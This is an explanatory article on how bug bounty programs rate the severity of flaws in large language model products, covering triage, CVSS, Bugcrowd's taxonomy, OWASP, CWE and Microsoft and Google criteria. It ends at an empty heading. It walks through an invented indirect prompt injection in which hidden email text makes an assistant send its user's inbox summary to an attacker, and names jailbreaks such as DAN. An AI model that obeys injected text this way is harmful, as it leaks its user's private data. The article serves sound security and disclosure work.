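# Severity Ratings for Large Language Model Vulnerabilities in Bug Bounty Programs

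## How a severity rating decides payment and repair

A bug bounty program is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws in its products. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad et al., 2023) traces the practice back to Netscape in 1995. Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run programs. Many companies use a platform, and the largest are HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The platform publishes the rules, receives reports and often lends staff to check them. Hackers are the people who look for flaws with permission and report them, and the program owner is the company that runs the program and pays the hackers.

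Severity is a judgement of how bad a flaw is, expressed as a word (Low to Critical) or a number. It largely determines how much the hacker earns and how soon the owner's engineers have to act. Hackers and owners argued about severity well before anyone offered bounties for flaws in large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. With LLMs, they often disagree even about whether a flaw exists.

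### The kinds of flaw

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types them into the conversation, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to grant a discount. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in material the model reads, such as a web page, a shared document or an email. The distinction matters for severity because a direct attacker is usually the model's own user, while indirect injection can affect a stranger who did nothing unusual.

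A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its maker has told it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. It need not involve anyone's account or data. Data leakage gives someone information they have no right to see, such as another customer's conversation or a private document, even though the content may be harmless. Model theft means copying the model, either by taking the file of numbers that makes it up or by asking it enough questions to train an imitation.

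Excessive permissions are a flaw in the design of the system around the model. Engineers often connect a model to tools, which makes it an agent that can act as well as answer. An agent that only needs to read a calendar but can also delete files has excessive permissions. The extra permissions do no harm by themselves, but they determine how much damage a successful injection can do.

Real reports tend to combine several of these, as in this invented example. A company sells an email service with an assistant that can read the user's inbox and send messages on the user's behalf. An attacker who knows only the user's address sends an email with hidden text, perhaps white letters on a white background, telling the assistant to summarise the inbox and send the summary to the attacker. Later, the user asks the assistant what came in that morning. The assistant reads the attacker's email along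 with the rest, treats the hidden text as an instruction, and sends the summary. A hacker finds this vulnerability using two test accounts and notices that the attack works on only some attempts.

### One report, from submission to disclosure

The hacker writes up the steps, attaches evidence and describes the harm. HackerOne (2025) advises hackers to propose a severity as well, to give the staff a first idea of the impact. So the first rating usually comes from the person who gains most from a high one. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) observe in *Narratives Mislead* that the impact sections of bounty reports routinely describe what a flaw could lead to, which may be much more than the hacker has demonstrated.

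The next step is triage, which means checking the report, deciding whether it is valid and in scope (whether the program covers that product and that type of flaw), and rating its severity. Under Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023), staff first check scope, then search for earlier reports of the same flaw, then try to reproduce it. Later they work with the hacker and the owner to agree on the outcome. On HackerOne, owners can hire the platform's staff to do the first check. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that passes this check still awaits the owner's review, and its severity can still change.

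A report can also fail here, and the hacker may then lose reputation as well as the reward. HackerOne adds 7 points to a hacker's public reputation when an owner resolves the reported flaw and none when the owner closes the report as "Informative", meaning true but requiring no action. It deducts 5 points for a report closed as "Not Applicable" and 10 for one closed as "Spam".

GitLab, which sells a software development platform, publishes its internal instructions in unusual detail. In its *HackerOne Process*, the security engineer on duty calculates a score for a valid report and suggests a reward. Colleagues then approve the award in a discussion thread called the bug bounty council. Low and Medium flaws need one approval, while High and Critical flaws need two. Explaining the score to the hacker is optional. GitHub, a competitor, describes a similar process in *How is the bounty reward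 determined?*, with at least two security engineers agreeing on the severity and the amount.

GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage for flaws rated Medium or above and the rest when the fix ships, though it may pay in full after 30 days if the fix is slow. Bugcrowd rates urgency from P1, the most urgent, to P5, which it describes as informational and not rewardable. Its software suggests a payout based on the priority, and the program owner can adjust the final amount.

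The team that built the affected product is responsible for repairing it. This work is called remediation, and it can mean a full fix, a partial safeguard or a warning to users. A high rating puts pressure on the team but doesn't force it to act. Bugcrowd, for example, tells hackers that the customer makes the final decision on whether to fix anything. After a fix, the hacker may get to test whether it works.

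Disclosure is the last step. GitLab waits 90 days after releasing a patch before publishing the details. Under HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide*, either side can ask for publication, but the owner has to approve it. A hacker who disputes any of the earlier decisions can ask the platform to mediate. But the platform generally cannot overrule the owner, so the owner or staff working on the owner's behalf make every binding decision from triage onward.

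### What one step in severity is worth

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to score a software flaw. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. In version 3, as Feng and colleagues describe it, the rater chooses a value for each of eight base metrics. Four concern how hard the attack is: where the attacker can reach the flaw from, how complex the attack is, what access rights the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to take some action. A fifth, confusingly also called Scope, records whether the damage extends to a part of the system under separate authority. The other three rate the harm to confidentiality, to integrity (whether the attacker can alter data) and to availability (whether the system keeps running). Each value has a fixed weight, and a formula turns the weights into a score from 0 to 10. Scores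 from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and above Critical.

The formula is fixed, but the eight answers that go into it are open to opinion. For example, a flaw in an ordinary web application that lets anyone on the internet read all its confidential data, but do nothing else, scores 7.5, which is High. If a victim must first click a link, the same flaw scores 6.5, which is Medium.

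The table below illustrates what such a difference can mean. It combines the amounts GitLab (2019) announced that November with the deadlines in GitLab's current repair timetable, *Vulnerability Resolution SLAs*, so it does not describe any current offer.

| Severity | CVSS score | Reward | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | $20,000 | 30 days, with a stopgap within 24 hours |
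| High | 7.0–8.9 | $10,000 | 30 days |
| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | $3,000 | 90 days |
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | $1,000 | 180 days |

If the owner rates the email example Medium, the hacker earns $3,000 and the engineers have three months to fix the flaw. A rating one step higher more than triples the reward and shortens the deadline to one month. If the rating is one step lower, the hacker earns only $1,000 and the flaw may stay open for half a year. If the owner closes the report as Informative, the hacker earns nothing and the engineers have no deadline.

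With fixed bands, a disagreement over a score also affects payment only if it crosses a band boundary. Moving from 6.9 to 7.0 adds $7,000 here, while moving from 7.0 to 8.9 adds nothing. Some owners pay a range within each band instead. GitHub's *Rewards Structure* lists $10,000 to $20,000 for High and $20,000 to $30,000 or more for Critical, so a strong High and a weak Critical can earn the same, but a hacker who correctly guesses the band still doesn't know the amount. GitHub also rates by its own written guidelines instead of CVSS.

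### Why both sides want to know the rating in advance

Hackers work before they are paid, and often for nothing, so they have to guess how much a search will earn them. When Akgul and colleagues asked hackers how they choose between programs, the table of rewards by type of flaw ranked third of 15 considerations, behind the program's scope and the expected reward.

There is good evidence that hackers respond to posted rewards. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products ("Tier 0") from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the flaws Google received in the 18 months before the change with those it received in the six months after, a total of 957. Google received three more Tier 0 flaws a month after the change, and reports that its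 reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Existing participants shifted towards the more valuable targets, and a handful of very productive newcomers joined, although the total number of newcomers hardly changed. The total number of flaws also rose by about 37%, but Wang and colleagues found no firm evidence that the reward change caused that increase.

A hacker can look up a product's tier before starting work, but somebody assigns the severity rating afterwards. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) point out in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, an economic model of bounty programs, that errors in classifying severity weaken the incentive to look for severe flaws. An owner whose ratings are erratic may therefore have to offer higher rewards or write clearer criteria to get the same effort. This is deduced from a model, not measured, but it fits what happened at Google.

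Program owners have to stay within a budget, but the demands on staff time may be a bigger burden than the rewards. Each High rating in the table gives a product team a month to fix the flaw, whatever else the team had planned. GitLab lets teams apply for extensions and tracks the share of flaws they close on time. If ratings drift upwards, engineers end up repairing modest flaws ahead of serious ones. Triage also takes skilled reviewers' time. At Google, most reports lead to no repair work. Since 2025, large numbers of poor reports written with AI have added to reviewers' workload across bug bounty programs.

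### What hackers complain about

Akgul and colleagues have done the fullest study of hackers' grievances to date. They asked 56 hackers to list what attracted or bothered them about bounty work, had 159 hackers rate the resulting 54 factors on a seven-point scale, and then interviewed 24 people. Slow or missing replies ranked first among the 16 challenges, and dissatisfaction with the owner's response ranked second. The researchers define this dissatisfaction as getting less than expected, for instance because the owner downgraded the severity.

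The gap between slow replies and disappointing responses is tiny. The authors gave each challenge a worth, π, such that the chance of a hacker ranking challenge *j* above challenge *k* is π_j / (π_j + π_k). Slow replies have a worth of 0.130 and disappointing responses 0.120, so a hacker has a 52% chance of ranking slow replies higher. Duplicates (reports of a flaw that somebody else reported first) have a worth of 0.078, so a hacker has about a 61% chance of ranking disappointing responses above them.

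Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with an owner's evaluation, usually over whether the flaw counted, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate, or whether they could publish it. Eight thought owners had misunderstood reports. Five suspected that companies manipulate hackers to avoid paying, and one of them described an owner who fixed the flaw, lowered the severity and stopped answering. Two said they might keep a flaw to themselves to avoid an argument over scope. Eight viewed the platforms' mediation negatively and five viewed it positively.

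These are hackers' own accounts, and the study has no matching interviews with owners. It also groups severity disputes with other disappointments, so it doesn't show how much of the frustration is about severity alone. The authors collected the lists in 2019 and recruited most of the raters from hackers with public reports in early 2020, before LLM bounties existed. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI companies' disclosure policies, reviewed the research on hackers and again found severity disputes among the consistent sources of frustration.

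Some of the suspicion may have a basis. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports and picked out 259 pairs with very similar text but different outcomes. The hacker with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs, and the hacker with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the rest, the two had equal reputations. In one pair, two hackers sent nearly identical evidence of clickjacking, which tricks a user into clicking on something hidden. Palo Alto Software fixed the flaw and paid. Kubernetes, a software project, closed its report as Informative because no sensitive action was at stake. Both decisions may have been right, since clickjacking can be harmful on one site and harmless on another. The pairs concern whether a report was valid, not how severe the flaw was, and the researchers chose them because their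 outcomes were inconsistent, so they can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is.

### What was unfamiliar about language models

Bug bounty programs developed their practices for software that behaves the same way every time. Piao, Li and Woods note that AI flaws often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside the usual attack models, which makes them harder to classify, report and repair.

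HackerOne pays only for flaws that can be reproduced, and GitLab warns its engineers that without reliable steps they will struggle to find the cause or check a fix. If the hidden email works one time in five, a triager who tries it three times will see nothing about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and could in good faith close the report as Not Applicable, in which case the hacker would lose 5 points. An attacker who sends ten of these emails, however, has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. It is also unclear whether a change to the model that only makes success rarer would count as a repair.

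The input is also ordinary language. Many older attacks depend on particular characters or malformed data, which engineers can describe exactly and block. The hidden text in the email is a polite request in plain English, and many rewordings might work just as well. That makes it hard to tell whether two hackers with differently worded emails have found one flaw or two, and under the usual rules for duplicates, only the first to report a flaw gets paid.

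The harm also depends on what the model can access. If a chatbot has no mailbox or tools, the worst result of the same hidden text is a strange reply. If an assistant can read a hospital manager's inbox and send mail without asking, the text may cause it to leak patients' records. The severity changes again if the user must confirm each email before the assistant sends it. Often the customer chooses these settings, and neither the hacker nor the company that made the model can see them. A rater therefore has to decide whether to score the type of flaw, the setup in which the hacker demonstrated it, or the worst setup a customer might plausibly have.

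## Giving each kind of flaw a fixed starting priority

A rater who can't see a customer's settings can rate the type of flaw instead. This requires a published list of flaw types with a default severity for each, so that hackers and program owners see the same rating before any work starts. The best-known list is Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT), which Bugcrowd released in early 2016 and made open source the following year. Each entry has a name, a place in a tree of categories and a starting priority from P1 to P5. A few entries are marked "varies" instead, and the triager has to rate each of those reports from scratch.

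The main argument for the list is that hackers can look up the likely priority and reward before deciding whether a search is worth their time. Bugcrowd (2024) adds that hackers can see from the list when extra evidence of exploitation might raise a priority, and that owners can use it to write their briefs (the published rules of a program) and set their scope. Triage should also go faster, because staff start from a default priority and only have to discuss reasons for departing from it. In an interview for Computer Weekly's *LLM series*, Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, said the aim was to get people "on the same page" about scope and impact.

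As evidence that this works, Bugcrowd reports that program owners have accepted hundreds of thousands of submissions rated with the VRT. That total shows the list is widely used, but not how often owners kept the default priority, which would be a better test.

### How Bugcrowd sets a baseline

Bugcrowd calls the default priority for a type of flaw its baseline. Its security engineers start with the impact that the industry generally attributes to the flaw. They then consider how often program owners on Bugcrowd accept reports of it, what priority owners give it on average, and how often owners exclude it from their scope. If the engineers think a flaw deserves P2, but owners reject most reports of it and rate the rest P4, the baseline would probably be lower than P2. Bugcrowd lists these factors without giving a formula for combining them, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much lower.

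The engineers review the list at a weekly one-hour meeting, the Vulnerability Roundtable, where they discuss new flaws, awkward cases and proposed priority changes. A change goes into the master version once the team agrees on it. Outsiders can also propose changes, and Bugcrowd invites public comments through its *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* page on GitHub.

Two changes in the release notes of Bugcrowd (2025) illustrate how this works in practice. In March 2019, Bugcrowd added a P2 entry for a way of stealing password-reset tokens and explained that its triage engineers had already been rating such reports P2. In April 2021, it lowered every entry about Flash, Adobe's discontinued browser plug-in, to P5.

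A baseline therefore combines how harmful a flaw is with how owners have tended to treat it. Bugcrowd warns customers that a base priority is not the same as industry-accepted impact. The combination helps hackers predict payments, but it works less well as a definition of severity, because a harmful flaw that most owners refuse to pay for will move down the list even though it does just as much harm. The process is probably also partly circular, since triagers start from the baseline, and today's baselines therefore influence the average priorities that Bugcrowd's engineers will consult when they next revise the list.

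The program owner decides the final priority. Bugcrowd says an owner might depart from the baseline because of the application's complexity, restrictions in the brief, or unusual impact. It also encourages hackers to report flaws they think the list underrates and to explain their reasoning. A hacker who disagrees with the outcome can formally request a response from the owner. According to Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026), hackers have been able to keep two such requests open at once since November 2025, but each request expires after ten business days if nobody answers.

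### The language-model entries

Bugcrowd (2023) announced the first VRT entries for LLMs, part of version 1.12, on 19 December 2023. Ads Dawson, a security engineer at the model developer Cohere, inspired and contributed to them. Dawson was also a core member of the team that produced a list of LLM risks for OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Bugcrowd deliberately made its entries overlap with that list.

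| Entry in version 1.12 | Starting priority | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P1 | Manipulating the prompt so that the model behaves maliciously |
| LLM output handling | P1 | Other software accepting the model's output without checks |
| Training data poisoning | P1 | Feeding the model material that distorts what it learns |
| Excessive agency or permission manipulation | P2 | Exploiting functions, permissions or autonomy beyond what the owner intended |
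| Denial of service by prompt | Varies | Prompts that crash the application or make it unusable for others |

Output handling is the closest of these to older web security. If a chatbot's reply contains code and a website displays it unchecked, the code can run in a visitor's browser. Engineers call this cross-site scripting, and it long predates chatbots. Training data poisoning is much harder for a bounty hacker to demonstrate, because proving it on a live product could mean corrupting the product.

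Bugcrowd did not add a separate LLM entry for data leakage. It expected leakage to become common but directed reports of it to an existing category, Disclosure of Secrets. It also did not add an entry for model theft, although OWASP's list included it at the time.

Bugcrowd released version 1.13 in April 2024 and, in July, version 1.14, which extended the list from security to discrimination. Bugcrowd defined eight kinds of bias in the announcement but gave no priorities for them:

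- Representation bias: the training data omits some groups or includes too little about them.
- Pre-existing bias: the training data contains historical or social prejudice.
- Processing bias: an algorithm makes biased decisions because of how it processes data.
- Aggregation bias: a model systematically favours some groups when it processes data from several.
- Confirmation bias: an algorithm selects information that supports existing beliefs and disregards the rest.
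- Systemic bias: a model consistently favours certain groups, because of its design or for historical reasons.
- Context ignorance: a model makes decisions without considering the wider context.
- Implicit bias: the developers' own biases affect the model's decisions.

These definitions would be hard to apply from outside the company. A hacker might show that a loan adviser gives worse advice to one group of customers. But most of the definitions depend on the cause, and the hacker can't see whether that is the training data, the algorithm or the developers' assumptions. Aggregation bias and systemic bias are hard to tell apart even from their definitions. The hacker's payment therefore depends partly on a guess, unless every kind of bias has the same priority.

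The announcements of later versions mostly concern other technologies. Bugcrowd devoted version 1.15 to blockchains and cryptocurrency. *VRT Update (1.17)*, dated 21 August 2025, describes a new category for cloud security and changes to the entries on misconfigured servers. Version 1.18, dated 9 March 2026, was the newest in Bugcrowd's customer changelog as of mid-April. If the customer opts in, it allows the platform to suggest a CVSS vector (a ready-made set of answers to the CVSS questions) for a report.

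None of these three announcements mentions a change to the LLM entries, but they are brief summaries and none covers version 1.16. The priorities in the table therefore date from December 2023 and may no longer be current.

Suggesting CVSS answers may bring back the problem that a default was meant to avoid. Before Bugcrowd can suggest answers for prompt injection, someone has to decide how much confidential data a typical injection exposes, even though the amount varies with each customer's setup.

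### Names without severities

Bugcrowd's LLM entries draw on a tradition of naming flaws without rating them. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the best-known list of names for LLM risks. As HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* sets it out, the 2025 edition runs in this order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Supply chain vulnerabilities, such as a compromised component from another company
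4. Poisoning of data or models
5. Careless handling of the model's output
6. Excessive agency
7. Leakage of the system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model
8. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the numerical index a model uses to search documents
9. Misinformation
10. Unbounded consumption, where an attacker runs up the owner's computing costs

The order of the OWASP list is a general judgement about risks to LLM applications and can't be used to rate a particular report. In the 2025 edition, OWASP moved output handling from second place to fifth and sensitive information disclosure from sixth to second, but an output-handling flaw that a hacker had already reported did not become less harmful as a result. Model theft no longer has its own place on the list, as it did in the previous edition, but a stolen model is still a serious loss for its owner.

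Security engineers also use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a much longer catalogue of the mistakes that make software vulnerable. The American non-profit MITRE maintains it. Each CWE number identifies a kind of mistake, unlike a CVE number, which refers to one known vulnerability in one product. MITRE added an entry for prompt injection in November 2024, after Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it that June.

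MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompts built so that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. In one example, a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and an attacker adds a request for a pirate-themed poem about a parrot, which the chatbot writes. In another, a joke-telling agent reveals a secret token. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual" and says they range from a reply containing racial slurs to an attacker running code on the owner's machine. All these cases can have the same CWE number, but a sensible rater would not give them all the same severity.

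Even choosing the CWE number can be difficult. MITRE's notes on CWE-1427 say that indirect injection and jailbreaks may need a different entry because the underlying mistake may be different. But the entry's main description also warns about untrusted material from outside sources, which is what indirect injection uses. Two careful triagers could therefore label the email example differently and both cite MITRE.

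In April 2026, MITRE published *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a grouping of 17 CWE entries. Only four are specific to AI, and the rest also occur in ordinary software. For example, the grouping lists excessive agency as another name for "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". MITRE's staff say it is still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI products from the weaknesses that make them possible.

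Bugcrowd's 2023 entries have the same problem. Prompt injection is an attack, excessive agency is a design mistake, and disclosure of secrets is a loss to the victim. One report can easily involve all three. This overlap matters because the VRT category chosen for a report determines its starting priority.

HackerOne rates a flaw's severity separately from its type. As HackerOne's *Weaknesses* explains, a hacker has to choose a type from a subset of the CWE when submitting a report, and the program owner's team can change it later. The owner can also disable or hide types that the program doesn't cover, which can stop a hacker from submitting them. Because severity is rated separately, a disagreement about the type needn't become one about the payout, but the hacker also can't use the type to predict the payout. HackerOne has used the OWASP list to advise customers about LLM risks, and two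 of its staff contributed to the list.

### Rating the email example

The email example starts at P1 under version 1.12 because the hidden text makes the assistant act against its user, which fits Bugcrowd's definition of prompt injection.

An owner could argue for excessive agency instead, which would make the report P2. However, the company designed the assistant to read the inbox and send messages, so those permissions are not excessive in themselves. Excessive agency would fit better if the company had meant the assistant to ask before sending anything and it did not ask. Output handling could also fit, because the mail system accepts the model's decision to send a message without checking it, and that would bring the report back to P1. A triager might also consider Disclosure of Secrets, because private data leaked. Most triagers would probably settle on prompt injection, because it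 fits the report most directly and the hacker would have little reason to propose a lower priority.

The baseline does not depend on how often the attack works. An injection that succeeds one time in five starts at P1, as does one that succeeds every time. Some owners set their own minimum success rate. For example, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hidden instructions hijacking a user's agent only if the hacker can reproduce the behaviour at least half the time, so an attack that works one time in five would earn nothing.

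The baseline is also the same whether the mailbox belongs to a hospital manager or to someone who uses it only for newsletters. Program owners can adjust the priority to reflect such differences, and Bugcrowd expects them to, but the hacker knows beforehand that the discussion will start at the top of the scale.

P1 is a reasonable starting point for this flaw, because a stranger can read someone's private correspondence by sending one email, and the victim only has to use the assistant normally. But Bugcrowd also put much less harmful behaviour under the same entry.

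### The objection from jailbreaks

Bugcrowd's definition of prompt injection for version 1.12 used jailbreaks as its examples: role-playing, "developer mode" and "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a well-known prompt that tells a chatbot to play a character with no rules. Under a literal reading, getting a chatbot to swear had the same starting priority as stealing an inbox.

Many program owners pay nothing for jailbreak reports. In an earlier version of its Bugcrowd brief, OpenAI used Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT) to set the initial priority of most findings, but it excluded jailbreaks such as DAN because, it said, they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. Above and below the exclusions it wrote "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT.", which suggests that many hackers had been submitting jailbreaks anyway. The safety bounty program that OpenAI opened in March 2026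 also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns for jailbreaks that could cause particular harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

Bugcrowd replies that a baseline is only a starting point, and it calls the VRT "non-prescriptive". It lists restrictions in a program's brief among the reasons a rating may differ from the baseline, so OpenAI was using the system as Bugcrowd intended. A hacker who read the whole brief would not have been misled. This is a good answer for any program with a carefully written brief.

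The default priority works less well when an owner adopts the VRT without mentioning jailbreaks. A hacker who reports a role-play jailbreak can point to the published P1 rating. The owner then has to pay the top rate for something it may consider trivial, or downgrade the report and appear to break a promise. The default has given the two sides different expectations, which it was meant to prevent.

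The size of the gap matters too. A hacker can still plan around a baseline that is one step too high. Here the outcome could be anything from the highest reward to nothing, so the hacker also needs to know how likely the owner is to accept the report. Suppose a program pays $5,000 for P1 and $300 for P4. If the owner accepts one jailbreak report in 20, each report is worth $250 on average. A P4 flaw that the owner accepts nine times out of ten is worth $270, so a hacker who looked only at the priorities would choose the less valuable target.

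Bugcrowd's engineers are supposed to consider how often owners reject or exclude a type of flaw, which should have reduced the problem. But they can't have had much of a record for LLM flaws in December 2023, and the announcement credits Dawson and the OWASP list instead. The first LLM priorities were therefore probably based more on what experts expected than on experience with reports. That is a defensible way to start a new category, but it makes later revisions especially important.

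The default still has some value when an owner departs from it, because both sides can see that the rating has changed. OpenAI promised a detailed explanation to any hacker whose report it downgraded. Without a published baseline, it would be harder to say what counts as a downgrade, and an owner could simply announce a low rating.

Bugcrowd could have marked prompt injection "varies", as it did for denial of service. That would have been more accurate, since the damage from either depends on what the owner has connected to the model, but hackers would have learned nothing about their likely reward. It would be better to divide the entry, keeping P1 for injections that expose another person's data and giving a much lower priority to those that only change what the attacker sees on their own screen. The VRT already allows variants of a flaw with their own priorities, such as the one Bugcrowd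 added for password-reset tokens in 2019. Microsoft goes further and bases the severity of a prompt injection on its security impact. The drawback is that a triager has to establish what the attack achieved before looking up the priority, so the hacker can no longer tell the priority from the flaw's name.

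## Rating a flaw by the harm it does to other users

Some program owners rate a flaw by what the attacker gains and who is harmed, and give much less weight to the technique. A stranger who reads a user's private mail does the same harm whether they used hidden text in an email, a stolen password or a badly configured server. On this view, all three leaks deserve similar ratings, while getting a chatbot to swear at a user who asked it to deserves no security rating because it harms nobody else. Microsoft and Google both rate flaws in their AI products largely in this way.

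Prompt injection is a good reason to rate flaws by the harm they do, because one technique can do very different kinds of damage. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to attack assistants built on Google's Gemini model. The results of the 14 attacks they demonstrated included spam, stolen data and video streamed from the user's device without permission.

Ratings based on harm may also last longer, because the things a victim can lose change slowly, while attackers keep finding new ways to hide and phrase instructions. 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws, followed similar reasoning when it began accepting reports about agents. It asked for prompt injections that exfiltrate data (send it out to the attacker), change data without authorisation, or run code or commands.

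### Microsoft's severity levels

Microsoft has four severity levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to do something first, such as click a link, it is Important. Microsoft separately lists injections that only influence the model's output.

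Microsoft applies the same levels to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input so that the model produces an incorrect output. For example, a slight change to an image might make a model mislabel it. This attack works quite differently from prompt injection, but Microsoft gives the two the same severity if they do the same damage.

Other attackers question a model to infer hidden information, such as what was in its training data. Microsoft rates these attacks by how confidential that information is, using the data classes it already had for its online services.

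| What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail missing from a record the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The content of individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
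| The model's design or weights (the numbers that make it up) | Critical | Important | Low |
| What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |

Under Microsoft's ratings, reconstructing confidential medical letters from a model's training data would be Important, while reconstructing public web pages by the same method would be Low. An attack counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident that the inferred information is right, but Microsoft does not publish a threshold.

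Microsoft counts harm to anyone except the attacker. "Harm to other users" is therefore a slightly too narrow description of the approach, since the main victim of model theft is the company that owns the model. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, whatever method the attacker uses.

The method of attack still somewhat affects severity. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and the distinction between Critical and Important depends on what the victim has to do, not on what the victim loses. A user whose inbox leaks loses just as much whether the attack took one click or none. But an attack that needs a click will usually catch fewer people, so the distinction makes sense if severity is meant to reflect expected harm.

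### How Microsoft's approach changed

Microsoft's earlier guidance classified flaws by type of attack. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) described nine threats to machine-learning systems, including poisoned training data and a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because someone has shone coloured light on the sign. Their list, written three years before ChatGPT, does not include prompt injection. The guidance helps engineers recognise attacks, but it now refers readers to the newer classification for severity levels.

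In August 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* used the term "command injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. The injected text had to change the model's behaviour substantially, for instance by making it perform a completely different task. Severity then depended on how the product used the response. Microsoft rated a flaw higher if other users saw the manipulated response or if it affected decisions about them, and ruled the flaw out of scope if only the attacker saw it.

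The current version uses the term "prompt injection" again, but its definition requires a specific security impact. A hacker who makes an assistant abandon its task and write a poem has substantially changed its behaviour but has not shown a security impact.

The classification also no longer includes system prompt extraction. In 2023, Microsoft listed it as a vulnerability whose severity depended on how confidential the prompt was. Microsoft has also dropped that version's category for attackers who tamper with a model during training, and it removed the category from its bounty table in September 2025 to match the classification.

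### How Microsoft pays by severity

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $100 to $30,000 for flaws in the Copilot assistant, which hackers must test with personal accounts. Low-severity flaws earn nothing. For the other levels, the reward depends on the type of flaw as well as its severity. These are some of the amounts for complete reports:

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate |
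|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Improper access control | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Inferring hidden information from the model | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |

Microsoft's awards still depend on the technique. It pays $12,000 for a Critical leak classed as information disclosure but only $8,000 for one classed as inference manipulation, even if the victim loses the same data. This difference is hard to defend if harm is all that counts. It may make sense as a way to buy reports, since an owner might pay less for flaws that are easier to find, but Microsoft does not give its reasons. Microsoft reduces the problem by paying the highest single award for which a report qualifies.

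The quality of a report can affect the payment more than the severity of the flaw. Microsoft pays a tenth of the full amount for an incomplete report, so an incomplete report of a Critical prompt injection earns $800, while a complete report of a Moderate one earns $1,000. A hacker with an incomplete report of an Important flaw would gain far more by completing it than by persuading Microsoft that the flaw is Critical.

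### Google's first criteria

Google (2023) published its criteria for AI reports that October. They covered attacks similar to those in Microsoft's classification, but Google used the criteria to decide which reports were in scope, not how severe each one was. Google accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses led to decisions directly affecting victims. It excluded content that hackers produced in their own sessions, including through jailbreaks.

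Google applied similar tests to other attacks:

- Extracting training data counted only if it revealed sensitive, non-public information.
- Extracting the developer's initial prompt counted only if the prompt contained sensitive information.
- Planting a hidden trigger in a model counted only if someone used the model's output to change a victim's account or data.
- Model theft counted only if the hacker extracted the exact design or weights of a confidential model.

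Google also excluded potentially harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible. The hacker had to show that the AI product added something to the attacker's abilities.

The email example did not fit these criteria well. The text is hidden from the victim, but reading an inbox does not obviously change the account. The hacker could have cited the message the assistant sent as a change, or relied on a general clause that admitted any valid security or abuse issue. An attack that only revealed private mail would have had to rely on that clause, even though the mail might be the most sensitive thing the victim had.

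Google handled these reports in its program for abuse risks, which are product features that can cause unexpected damage when people misuse them. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as they stood in early 2025, a panel judged each report on impact and probability:

| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70–$5,000 | $1,337 |
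| **Medium probability** | $3,133.70–$5,000 | $1,337 | $100–$500 |
| **Low probability** | $1,337 | $100–$500 | Public credit only |

Google judged impact by the potential privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and by the number of users at risk. It judged probability by what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and by how likely the victim was to notice. It did not mention how often an attack succeeds, which would have been useful for judging unreliable attacks on language models.

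The email example would probably have counted as high impact. Its probability is more debatable, because the attacker needs only an address but the victim might notice the sent message. The panel could have paid up to $13,337 if it rated the probability high, but at most $5,000 if it rated it medium. Google reserved the right to pay more or less than the table listed, for example less for an attack that required unusual user interaction.

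### Google's AI program

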